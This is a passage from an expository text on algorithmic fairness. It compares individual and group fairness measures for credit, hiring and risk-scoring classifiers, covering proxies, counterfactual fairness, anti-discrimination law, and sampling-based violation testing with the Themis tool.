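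Under the Lipschitz condition, the two people in each pair have chances of approval that differ by at most the distance between them. Averaged over all the pairs, this means the groups' approval rates differ by at most the earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, some classifier that meets the condition has a gap of exactly this size. The Lipschitz condition therefore guarantees near-equal approval rates only when the earthmover distance between the groups is small.

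Suppose two green applicants earn $40,000 and $60,000, and two purple applicants earn $30,000 and $50,000. The distance between two people is their difference in income divided by $100,000. Pairing $40,000 with $30,000 and $60,000 with $50,000 gives an average distance of 0.1. The other pairing gives 0.2, so the earthmover distance is 0.1 and the approval rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A classifier that approves each person with probability income/$100,000 reaches this limit, because the average chance of approval is 50% for the green applicants and 40% for the purple ones.

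The same-label requirement corresponds to a distance of 0 between people with identical non-protected attributes and 1 between all others. The earthmover distance is then the share of each group left unmatched after we pair as many people as possible with an exact counterpart in the other group. If the race-blind lender's only input were whether a score reaches 60, we could pair 30 applicants from each group who reach it and 40 who don't. That leaves 30 of the 100 applicants in each group unmatched, so the distance is 0.3. The lender's gap of 30 points is the largest that the requirement allows here.

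With many detailed attributes, few people have an exact counterpart in the other group, so the distance approaches 1 and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. If every combination of attributes is equally common in both groups, the distance is 0 and demographic parity must hold. This agrees with the result of Galhotra and colleagues for a classifier with no violating pairs.

The theorem concerns demographic parity, but we can apply the same pairing argument to the people in each group who would repay. The distance between those two smaller groups then limits the gap in true positive rates.

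Dwork and colleagues also show how much harm a large distance can permit. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, 90% of its members have low credit scores, and an equal number of majority members do too. In a population of 1,000, that is 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 others. A company could show everyone with a low score an advertisement designed to drive them away. It would treat similar people identically, yet lose 90% of its minority customers and only 10% of the rest. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest imposing demographic parity and relaxing the Lipschitz condition between the groups.

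### What a tester needs for each measure

The three measures need different information, which often decides which one a tester can use.

| Measure | Sample of real people, with their group | True outcomes | Ability to run the model on chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | yes | no | no |
| Equalised odds | yes | yes | no |
| Same-label requirement | only to estimate a violation rate for real people | no | yes |

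Journalists or regulators who study a secret credit-scoring model may have only the scores, the outcomes and people's race. They can use these to calculate demographic parity and equalised odds, but they cannot run the same-label test because they cannot run the model on altered inputs. The developer of a new model can often run that test before anyone has applied, but does not yet have the data on real applicants needed for the two group measures.

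True outcomes are the hardest data to obtain, especially for rejected applicants. Hardt and colleagues used defaults on other accounts, which are a partial substitute. They also warn that recorded outcomes may be unreliable or biased, in which case error rates that are equal in the data may not be equal in reality.

Group measures also cannot distinguish between some situations that many people would judge differently. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant record, such as a driving history, with race or a stand-in for it, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only income, which is correlated with race and directly affects repayment. Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that scores, outcomes and race have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so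 any test that uses only those three quantities gives the same result in both.

Running the model can distinguish the two worlds if race itself is an input, because changing race changes the score in the first world but not in the second. But if the model in the first world uses language instead of race, the same-label test can't distinguish them either.

The measures also produce different kinds of evidence. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. A violating pair provides this, because an applicant can show that the same application with a different race would have succeeded. The failure of a group measure concerns averages and does not identify anyone who received a wrong decision. Ben-David and colleagues also want measures of individual unfairness to record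 who is worse off, so that a tester can see how the harm is split between groups. In the example of renters and homeowners, this record would show equal numbers of green and purple applicants losing loans because of their race.

### Whether the measures move together in practice

There is little direct evidence on whether classifiers that do well on group measures also have few violating pairs. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, write that individual and group fairness can be correlated, citing two earlier studies. Some correlation would not be surprising. If a network mostly favours one race, training it to rely less on race should reduce both the violation rate and the gap in approval rates.

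Galhotra and colleagues, however, tested 12 programs from earlier research that had tried to remove discrimination by race or gender. They report that the techniques failed in many situations, and that programs sometimes discriminated against as much as 98% of a part of the input space. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Zhou altered the Census Income data to bring the groups closer to parity, and individual fairness fell.

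*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) compared measures of fairness in recommender systems that can be applied to both groups and individuals. Across eight runs on three datasets, recommendations could be highly fair to groups and very unfair to individuals. This confirms that averages can hide large differences, but the measures did not test altered inputs, so the result provides little evidence of how often changing a protected attribute changes a label.

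Group measures tend to agree with one another. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied eight bias-reduction methods to 32 tasks and recorded the 256 resulting changes in each measure. The gap in approval rates and two measures based on error rates were positively correlated. Larger improvements accompanied lower approval rates for the privileged group and higher ones for the other group.

A method could improve a group measure by making the model rely less on race, which would reduce the number of pairs that differ only in race but get different labels. It could also do so by setting separate thresholds for each racial group, which would create more such pairs. A developer who improves a group measure therefore has to run the same-label test separately to find out which has happened.

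### Whether they conflict in principle

Binns gives the example of an employer whose hiring model favours men. After the employer adjusts the model, a man who would previously have had an interview no longer gets one. He complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Many technical papers treat such cases as a conflict between individual and group fairness, and aim for the best compromise.

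Binns argues that individual and group fairness measures do not rest on conflicting principles. The rule that similar people should be treated similarly does not settle which people are similar. Two applicants of different races count as similar only if we leave race out of the comparison, and we need a reason to leave it out. One reason is the egalitarian idea that people should not lose out because of circumstances they did not choose. But the same idea can also justify adjusting other attributes. If a college concludes that discrimination lowers one group's admissions test scores by an average of 100 points, it can treat a score of 1500 from that group as equivalent to 1600 from another.

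On this view, the real disagreement is about why the groups differ. Someone who thinks the differences come from personal choices can use an individual measure that compares people on their recorded attributes, or a group measure such as equal calibration, which requires a given predicted probability to be equally accurate for every group. Someone who blames unjust social structures can use an individual measure that adjusts the attributes before comparing people, or can require demographic parity, which is a group measure.

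This argument does less to reconcile the same-label requirement with demographic parity, because the requirement leaves no room for the adjustment. Two applicants with the same recorded attributes must get the same label, whatever each had to overcome to obtain them. Binns accepts that comparing unadjusted attributes conflicts with demographic parity. The test assumes that a score of 55 means the same thing for the green applicant who lost out as for the identical purple one who was chosen, but that is the point in question.

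Binns also questions how individual these measures are. A model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, based on what happened to earlier people like them, so it still generalises about a group, though a much smaller one. Assessing someone as an individual would mean considering facts that the model never receives. *People are not coins* (2022) draws a related distinction in reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden, who had described a fair way of making predictions that fails every common group measure except calibration. It argues that Hedden's example involves predictions about individuals, whereas predictions based on group statistics may wrong people by not treating them as individuals. Group measures such as equalised odds may therefore still be necessary for the second kind of prediction.

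Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, accepts individual fairness as one tool among several but denies that it can define fairness. One of his objections is that choosing a measure of similarity already requires moral judgements about what should count. Another is that treating similar people similarly is not enough. In his example, a college system treats all applicants alike by rejecting everyone, but this wrongs the capable students. The system also satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, because the rates they compare are zero for every group.

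Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, goes further and argues that group measures can replace the Lipschitz condition. Eva doubts that anyone can choose the distances between people in a principled way, because equally accurate models may rely on different attributes and so imply different distances, and human judges may be biased. Eva proposes base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their actual rates of the outcome. If we score each loan as 1 and each refusal as 0, the race-blind lender fails this test, because its approval rates differ by 30 points while the repayment rates differ by only 10.

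Much of this criticism does not apply to the same-label requirement, which uses no scale of similarity. Eva's replacement, base rate tracking, would also miss some failures that the requirement detects. The lender that approves only green renters and purple homeowners satisfies base rate tracking, demographic parity and equalised odds, even though changing any applicant's race would reverse the decision. Eva argues that a similar case need not be unfair to the group as a whole, because some members are treated better than they should be and others worse. That may be right about the group, but the lender still refuses a green homeowner a loan that it would give to an otherwise identical purple applicant.

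## Proxies, causes and justified differences

A lender can guarantee that its model passes the same-label test by never giving the model the protected attribute, a policy called fairness through unawareness. If race is not an input, changing it cannot change the label. But the model can still discriminate, because other inputs carry information about race. The test can also be too strict, ruling out differences in labels that may be needed for accuracy or justice.

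### Discrimination without the protected attribute

The best-known example is redlining, in which banks refused or limited services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour. Suppose 90 of 100 purple applicants live in the south of a city and 90 of 100 green applicants live in the north. A lender that refuses everyone in the south and approves everyone else approves 90% of green applicants and 10% of purple ones, but produces no violating pairs.

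*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a version that can also satisfy equal calibration, a common statistical check. A bank predicts default from the neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If both races default equally often within each neighbourhood, the predictions pass the check, but the bank still turns away purple applicants with good finances because their neighbours often default.

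Dwork and colleagues call this kind of hidden information a redundant encoding. Months of online activity can reveal someone's sex or sexual orientation even after a company has deleted the fields that state them. Dwork and colleagues cite a study of Facebook friendships in which researchers predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends. An encoding can affect decisions even if nobody at the company knows it exists.

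Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, consider the extreme case in which some function g recovers the protected attribute exactly from the other inputs, so that p = g(n). Replacing p with g(n) turns any rule f(p, n) into f(g(n), n), which uses only n. The new rule gives every real applicant the same label as the old one but has no violating pairs. A deep network could learn g in its hidden layers without anyone programming it.

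Exact encodings are unlikely, but partial ones are common and can produce odd results. Lipton and colleagues invented hiring data in which a classifier that relied on work experience hired women at 26% of the rate for men. They trained a second classifier to equalise the rates, using sex during training but not as an input to the finished model. It learned to favour long hair, which raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's but cut accuracy from 96% to 74%. The second classifier rejected some short-haired women whom the first would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the first would have rejected. Neither classifier takes sex as an input, so both pass the same-label test.

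### Direct use and accepted reasons

Defenders of the test can reply that it isolates direct use of a protected attribute and was never meant to detect every kind of discrimination. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal framework, the test measures a "controlled direct effect", which is the change in an outcome when we change one cause and hold fixed everything between it and the outcome.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain the controlled direct effect with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. To find the controlled direct effect in mathematics, we imagine that everyone applies to mathematics and compare the results when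 every form says "male" and when every form says "female". A same-label test of an admissions model makes the same comparison if department is a non-protected attribute.

Whether the model should then pass depends on what we think of department choice. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The lower overall rate for women is acceptable if department choice is resolving, but may not be if women avoided some departments because those departments were hostile to them.

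Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways to judge the causal paths from a protected attribute to a decision. A sceptic objects to every path unless it passes through a resolving variable. A more benevolent observer accepts every path except those through a variable that someone has labelled a proxy.

The same-label test in effect treats every non-protected attribute as resolving, so a difference in postcode can justify different labels just as a difference in income can. This makes testing easier, because the tester does not need a theory of how applicants came to have their attributes. A violating pair is still good evidence that the model uses the protected attribute directly. But a pass supports only the claim that the model does not use the attribute directly, which is much weaker than the claim that it does not discriminate.

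Banning proxies as well would be difficult. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every useful input is at least partly correlated with membership of a protected group, and that some strongly correlated inputs, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate. Legal definitions of a proxy tend to depend on whether the decision maker intended it as a replacement for the protected attribute. Such definitions are hard to apply to a trained network, which has no intentions.

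### The red car

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) propose a requirement that accounts for proxies. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different, with everything the attribute causes changed accordingly. If the prediction involves chance, its probabilities must stay the same.

In their example, an insurer wants to predict drivers' accident risk. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, makes accidents more likely and also makes people prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Let A be 1 for that race and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, and let X be the strength of the preference for red. In the simplest version,

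X = A + U and accident risk = U.

Suppose a driver has A = 1 and U = 1, so their preference is 2, and the insurer adds a surcharge whenever the predicted risk is 2 or more. We can compare a predictor that uses X alone with one that uses X − A.

| Predictor | This driver | A changed to 0, X held at 2 | A changed to 0, X recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, surcharge | 2, surcharge | 1, no surcharge |
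| X − A | 1, no surcharge | 2, surcharge | 1, no surcharge |

The third column gives the same-label test, which X passes and X − A fails. The last column gives the counterfactual test, where the results are reversed. To fill it in, we calculate the driver's aggressiveness from the known values, U = 2 − 1 = 1, then set A to 0 and recalculate the preference as X = 0 + 1 = 1.

X − A is also the more accurate predictor here, because it equals U exactly. If the insurer supplies both columns, ordinary linear regression produces this predictor without any special fairness method, since the best weights are 1 for X and −1 for A. Deleting race introduces the unfairness, because the regression can then use only X and charges drivers of one race more for a preference that has nothing to do with their driving.

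X − A fails the same-label test because it still treats people differently. Two drivers with X = 2 pay different premiums because of their race. The insurer can argue that the same preference is evidence of different behaviour, since U is 1 for the driver with A = 1 and 2 for the driver with A = 0. That defence depends on whether the equations used to infer U are correct.

Kusner and colleagues applied the same idea to a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex had biased both inputs. One method predicted each score from race and sex and used only what was left after subtracting that prediction, much as X − A does. The typical error in predicted grades was 0.873 with all inputs, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 with the remainders. Another method, which estimated a hidden "knowledge"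 variable, had an error of 0.929. The loss of accuracy was modest, although the grades used to measure it may also have been biased.

They also used a fitted causal model to simulate students with a different race or sex. The model that omitted race and sex still changed its predictions with the simulated race, but hardly changed them with the simulated sex, because sex had little effect on the scores. So unawareness came close to counterfactual fairness for sex but not for race.

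### What the causal version has to assume

The result for X − A holds only if the equations describe how drivers come to prefer red cars. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are generally impossible to confirm, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments on every variable.

A deliberately strange rival to the red-car model shows why. Suppose U is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. For drivers with A = 0, X and accident risk both equal U, as before. For drivers with A = 1, X is now 3 − U and accident risk is 2 − U. Their preferences are still 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and their risk is still X − 1. A survey would give the same results under either model, and so would an experiment that could somehow assign race at random.

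The two models imply different counterfactuals for the same driver. For example, a driver with A = 1 and X = 3 has X − A = 2. Under the original model, this driver has U = 2 and would have had X = 2 if A were 0, so X − A would still be 2. Under the rival, the driver has U = 0 and would have had X = 0, so X − A would fall to 0. The same predictor is therefore counterfactually fair under the original model and unfair under the rival. We reject the rival because it is absurd for race to reverse everyone's temperament, but the data did not rule it out.

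In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a city predicts arrests from where people live. Segregation affects where people of each race live, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. Because the neighbourhood itself affects arrests, regression on race and neighbourhood does not give a counterfactually fair predictor. An analyst therefore has to decide which effects are present before choosing a method.

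Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even if everyone agrees which variables are resolving, no measure based only on data collected without experiments can always determine whether the most accurate predictor discriminates along an unaccepted path. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, adds that a classifier designed to be causally fair will be unfair in use if its assumptions are wrong. The thesis offers tools for calculating how unfair it could become if an unrecorded factor affects several variables at once. These tools can show whether a conclusion is fragile, but someone still has to judge how large the unrecorded influence might be.

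Counterfactual fairness is closer to what many people care about, but the result of testing for it depends on a theory of society as well as on the model. The same-label test doesn't need such a theory, because the tester can change an input and observe what the model does.

### Comparing real applicants

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, compare each applicant with a real applicant from the other group to try to avoid both altered inputs and causal equations. They object that changing only someone's race can describe a kind of person who rarely exists, for example because segregation has tied race to postcode.

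The tester first lists the financial attributes that may legitimately affect a lending decision, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, and leaves out suspected proxies. For each applicant, the program then looks for the person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the closest values for those attributes. It puts the attributes on a common scale before measuring distance, and can reject a match that is too far away.

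Matching applicants across groups can catch redlining. A green applicant from the north might be matched with a purple applicant from the south who has the same income and debts. The purple applicant keeps their own postcode, so a lender that refuses everyone in the south gives the two different labels. The same-label test holds the postcode fixed, so it would miss the problem.

Popoola and Sheppard also compare how much each input contributed to the two predictions. On German Credit, an ordinary network gave about 24% of applicants a different label from their match, with noticeably different contributions from the inputs. For about another 68%, the labels agreed but the contributions differed, which they call hidden bias.

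That reading is open to doubt, because matched applicants differ in more than their group. As with the relaxed same-label requirement, a model that ignores the protected attribute and all its proxies can still give two similar people different labels. One could check this by matching applicants with their nearest neighbours in the same group and seeing how often their labels differ. Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that their matches show what would have happened to the same person with a different protected attribute.

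The method also needs true outcomes, which lenders lack for people they refused, and someone has to judge which attributes are legitimate. For the German Credit dataset, the list of financial attributes includes age, which other researchers treat as protected in the same data. The dataset also does not record sex reliably.

### When the label ought to change

Corbett-Davies and Goel, who call the requirement "anti-classification", argue that it can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. In many places, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the risk for women.

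Their evidence comes from the COMPAS scores in Broward County, which run from 1 to 10 and do not take sex into account. Among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Across the range, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower.

Suppose a judge considers the benefit of preventing a crime to be twice the harm of detaining someone. Detention is then worthwhile only if the chance of a crime is at least 50%. By that standard, the judge should detain the men with a score of 7 and release the women with the same score. If the judge detains everyone who scores 7 or more, some women will be in jail while men with a score of 6, who are more likely to reoffend, go free. A model that took sex into account could detain fewer people without reducing public safety, but it would produce violating pairs.

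Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant objected to the use of sex on due process grounds. The state's Supreme Court accepted it, reasoning that it improved accuracy and so benefited defendants as well as the justice system. The court did not decide whether the practice violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The argument depends on the quality of the outcome data. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones such as drug use. A model trained on such arrests with race as an input could raise the scores of Black defendants because of how the police had behaved. Using a protected attribute can therefore improve the prediction of recorded outcomes while making decisions less fair. Arrests for violent crime may be less distorted,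 but the outcome data must be checked in a similar way before a model uses sex as an input.

Medicine has clearer examples. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. Men have more muscle on average, so the same creatinine level usually indicates worse kidney function in a woman. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation includes sex for this reason. For a 60-year-old with 1.2 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it estimates kidney function at about 69 for a man and 52 for a woman. Persistent results below 60 count as chronic kidney disease, so a classifier that flags them would give these two patients different labels. Making the labels match would either miss the woman's disease or wrongly flag the man.

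The 2009 version of the equation also raised the estimates for Black patients by about 16%. This made their kidneys appear healthier and could delay access to specialist care or a transplant. The 2021 version dropped race and kept sex. Whether a protected attribute belongs in a prediction depends on what it stands for and what harm it may cause, and the same-label test measures neither.

Dwork and colleagues describe a case in which the same qualification means different things in different groups. Suppose one culture steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while another does the reverse. An employer that hires only finance graduates will get the less talented students from the first culture. To hire the most talented people from both, it has to treat the same degree differently depending on the applicant's background.

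They also propose a method of "fair affirmative action" for cases where a society wants equal rates between groups whose members differ in their recorded qualifications. The method first matches each member of the disadvantaged group with members of the other group, covering that other group evenly and keeping the total distance small. It then chooses a fair policy for the other group and treats members of the disadvantaged group like the people they were matched with.

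We can apply this to the earlier example, in which the green applicants earn $40,000 and $60,000 and the purple applicants earn $30,000 and $50,000. Suppose the lender gives the green applicants a 40% and a 60% chance of a loan, respectively. Similar purple applicants must have similar matches. The two purple applicants are 0.2 apart, so their matching probabilities may differ by at most 0.2. The best allowed matching pairs the $30,000 applicant with the $40,000 applicant with probability 0.6 and with the $60,000 applicant with probability 0.4. These probabilities are reversed for the $50,000 applicant.

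The purple applicants' chances are then 48% and 52%, so both groups average 50%. Similar people within each group still have similar chances, but the purple applicant on $30,000 now has a better chance than the green applicant on $40,000.

One justification for such a result, from Dwork and colleagues, is that the original distances may not reflect potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. The strongest members of one group may then be most similar to the strongest members of the other, even if their records differ. On this view, the requirement to treat identical records identically is part of the problem, but anyone who rejects the view will see the green applicant as the victim of discrimination.

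### Whether race can change on its own

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains that, on the usual account, race caused worse treatment if the person would have been treated better had only their race been different. Critics doubt that changing only a person's race is a coherent possibility.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, illustrates the counterfactual account with a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Paired audits likewise change the signs of race and keep everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments are possible but thinks the account misunderstands race. Social constructivists hold that slavery, segregation and other practices created racial categories and gave skin colour its significance.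 Race also shapes what a person's other characteristics mean, so two people who seem to differ only in race are not otherwise identical in the way the comparison requires.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. Finding a causal effect is therefore not enough to detect it. We also need an account of what the racial category is and a moral theory of how people should be treated given its history.

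Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a related objection to causal diagrams, which assume that we can change one causal link and leave the others as they are (modularity). In the Berkeley example, the diagram shows sex as a trait that causes department choice. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what gives it its social meaning, so without them we would no longer be talking about sex as we know it. They suggest diagrams that show what makes up a social category, which people could use to ask how its meaning would change if those parts were different.

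*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists three common responses to the problem of changing race alone. One is to study the decision maker's perception of race. Another is to treat race as a cluster of components and study the effects of changing each. The third, Kohler-Hausmann's, is to stop using counterfactual methods to model discrimination.

Kusner and colleagues take a position close to the first two. They regard a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. Randomising the names on job applications, for example, changes how employers perceive race. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that the case against race being a cause rests on two false premises, and that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause.

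Another reply is to switch to "backtracking" counterfactuals, as *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) does. These describe what earlier circumstances would have had to be different for someone to belong to another group. This avoids assuming that we can change race while leaving its causes alone, but it still requires a model of how the earlier circumstances affect everything else.

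The objection is weaker against the same-label test itself than against interpretations of its results. A tester who changes a race code makes a clearly defined change to one number in a row of data. If the label changes, the classifier depends on the code. The objection is stronger against counterfactual fairness, which requires specifying who the applicant would have been if their race had been different.

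The critics doubt that matching labels show equal treatment. Suppose two applicants each have savings of $10,000, but discriminatory lending had prevented one applicant's family from buying a home. The classifier treats their savings as equivalent. Whether it should is a moral question, and holding savings fixed in the test does not settle it.

Fleisher argues that a measure of similarity needs prior moral judgements, and warns that one learned from people's opinions may absorb their implicit biases. For many tasks, the relevant values may also be impossible to put on a single scale. A college, for instance, might have no principled way to say how much musical talent equals a given exam score.

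The same-label requirement avoids the last two problems because it doesn't require measuring how similar two different qualifications are. It still requires moral judgements about which attributes to protect, and any attribute left off the list can justify any difference in treatment. These judgements are at least few and easy to see, so a critic can object to the omission of age or disability without studying a complicated distance formula.

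### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main concepts of discrimination that correspond loosely to the tests discussed so far. Disparate treatment covers decisions that explicitly use a protected characteristic, as well as intentional discrimination through proxies. Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group.

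The same-label requirement most resembles the first. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Pearl supports his causal account with a court's opinion in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. According to the court, the main question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have made a different decision if only the worker's race had been different. For a classifier, a violating pair shows that changing only the protected attributes changes the label.

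The same-label test matches disparate treatment imperfectly in both directions. Literacy tests for voters did not mention race, but officials used them to keep Black Americans from voting. A classifier built for the same purpose could pass the same-label test and still amount to disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "treatment parity", for the technical condition that a model does not take the protected attribute as an input.

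Conversely, an employer can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act if race or sex was a "motivating factor" in an employment decision, even if other factors also motivated it. Suppose an employer scores job candidates with a formula that, like the earlier lender's, adds 0.3 for one sex. A candidate far from the decision boundary might argue that sex was a motivating factor, although the same-label test finds no violating pair for that candidate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also question the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

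Disparate impact is closer to the group measures, except that a justification can excuse a gap. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The US Supreme Court ruled the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive, because it found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. The rule would have passed a same-label test, because two employees with the same education got the same answer. Demographic parity would have detected the gap, but it would also have ruled out a diploma requirement that the job needed.

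The legal position in the United States has changed since Corbett-Davies and Goel described it in 2018, when universities could consider race in admissions to promote diversity. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which makes public policies modelled on fair affirmative action harder to defend in the US. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal Title VII, which has included disparate impact in its text since 1991.

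European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU has been stricter than many American states about sex-based insurance pricing. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of statistics, so from December 2012 even accurate statistics were not a sufficient reason to vary premiums by sex.

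The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most credit scoring of individuals and many recruitment systems as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and under strict conditions they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct those biases. The Act does not prescribe the same-label requirement or any other numerical measure of fairness, so a provider that reports no violating pairs has evidence about direct use of the protected attribute but still has to examine indirect discrimination.

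## Measuring how often the label changes

One violating pair proves that a classifier fails the same-label requirement, but a lender deciding how to respond will also want to know what share of applicants the fault affects. To estimate this share, called the violation rate, a tester draws many inputs at random, checks each one by changing its protected attributes, and calculates the fraction that are discriminatory instances.

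We can calculate the rate exactly for the earlier lender whose score adds 0.3 for one sex. With income in whole thousands up to $200,000 and debt in whole thousands up to $100,000, 757 of the 20,301 combinations fall in the band where sex decides the loan, so the violation rate is 3.7%. A random sample of 1,000 combinations would usually contain between 26 and 49 from that band. The precision depends on the number of draws, so 1,000 would work just as well for a network with trillions of possible inputs.

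### How Themis estimates the rate

Themis, the tool from Galhotra and colleagues, automates this procedure. The user supplies the program, a list of attributes with their permitted values, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis then works as follows:

1. It draws a complete input at random, with every permitted combination equally likely, and records the program's label.
2. It goes through the other inputs that have the same non-protected attributes. As soon as one gets a different label, it counts the original input as a discriminatory instance and moves on.
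3. It divides the count by the number of inputs drawn so far, r, to get a running estimate, p.
4. Once r has passed a set minimum, it computes the margin of error, z × √(p(1 − p)/r), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. It stops if the margin is small enough, and otherwise draws again, up to a fixed maximum.

Themis stores every result, so it can reuse a test it ran for race when the user asks about race and sex together. Galhotra and colleagues call the final estimate the causal discrimination score, which is the violation rate when every possible input counts equally.

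The method assumes that each attribute has a limited set of values, so the user has to divide numbers such as age or income into ranges. This can hide violations. If a tester represented income only by $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and so on, no applicant with $10,000 of debt would fall in the lender's band of $47,500 to $55,000.

The stopping rule works well when violations are common. At a rate of 13%, about 300 draws give a margin of 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. For the lender with a rate of 3.7%, the same settings require only about 96 draws, and the interval includes zero. The formula fails when the sample contains no violations, because p and the margin are then both zero, however few inputs the tester has drawn. The first 50 draws from this lender would contain no violations about 15% of the time. Themis would then stop and report a rate of zero with a margin of error of zero,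 unless its minimum sample size were higher than 50.

Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose violation rate reaches a given threshold, such as 75%, instead of testing a set that the user names. The 13 attributes in the Census Income experiments form 8,191 possible sets, and the 20 in German Credit form over a million. Testing them all would take too long, so Themis starts with the smallest sets. Once a set reaches the threshold, Themis skips every larger set that contains it, because adding an attribute can't lower the rate. For example, if marital status alone reaches the threshold, 4,095 larger sets don't need testing.

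With a 75% threshold, this pruning reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 148. For one program the number fell from 205,000 to 279, while for others it hardly changed. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few very large reductions, was 26. Pruning helps most on programs that discriminate heavily, because small sets of attributes reach the threshold early. It doesn't help when a program is nearly fair, or when the tester only needs the rate for one fixed set, such as race.

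### What Themis found in 20 programs

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs trained on Census Income or German Credit. Eight used standard machine learning with no attempt at fairness. The other 12 came from four earlier methods that modified logistic regression, decision trees and naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) to avoid discrimination by race or gender. The table shows some of the results for Census Income.

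| Program | Designed to avoid discrimination by | Attribute tested | Gap between groups | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | gender | gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Decision tree | gender | race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes | race | race | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Naive Bayes | race | gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Logistic regression | neither | race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

The first row is a real case of biases that cancel out. The decision tree gave men and women the favourable label almost equally often, yet changing gender changed the label for 11% of inputs. Both fairness methods in the table also had violation rates above 34% for the attribute they were not designed to handle. Programs not designed to be fair usually had lower violation rates than those that were, except for logistic regression.

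The results are given to more decimal places than the method's precision justifies. For naive Bayes and gender, the gap between groups is larger than the violation rate. Galhotra and colleagues prove that this is impossible when every input counts equally, so sampling error probably explains the difference.

Changing several attributes at once produced the highest rates. The decision tree reached 77.2% when gender, marital status and race could all change, and one of the ordinary programs reached 98.1% for country and race. The 98.1% is hard to reconcile with that program's other results. Changing race alone changed the label for only 0.05% of inputs. If race almost never matters, whatever the country, nearly all the changes must come from country, which should have a rate close to 98% by itself. But country is not listed among the single attributes with rates of at least 5% for that program.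 The 38.40% for race and 34.50% for gender are therefore safer examples of how badly a program can fail.

### What a sample without violations can rule out

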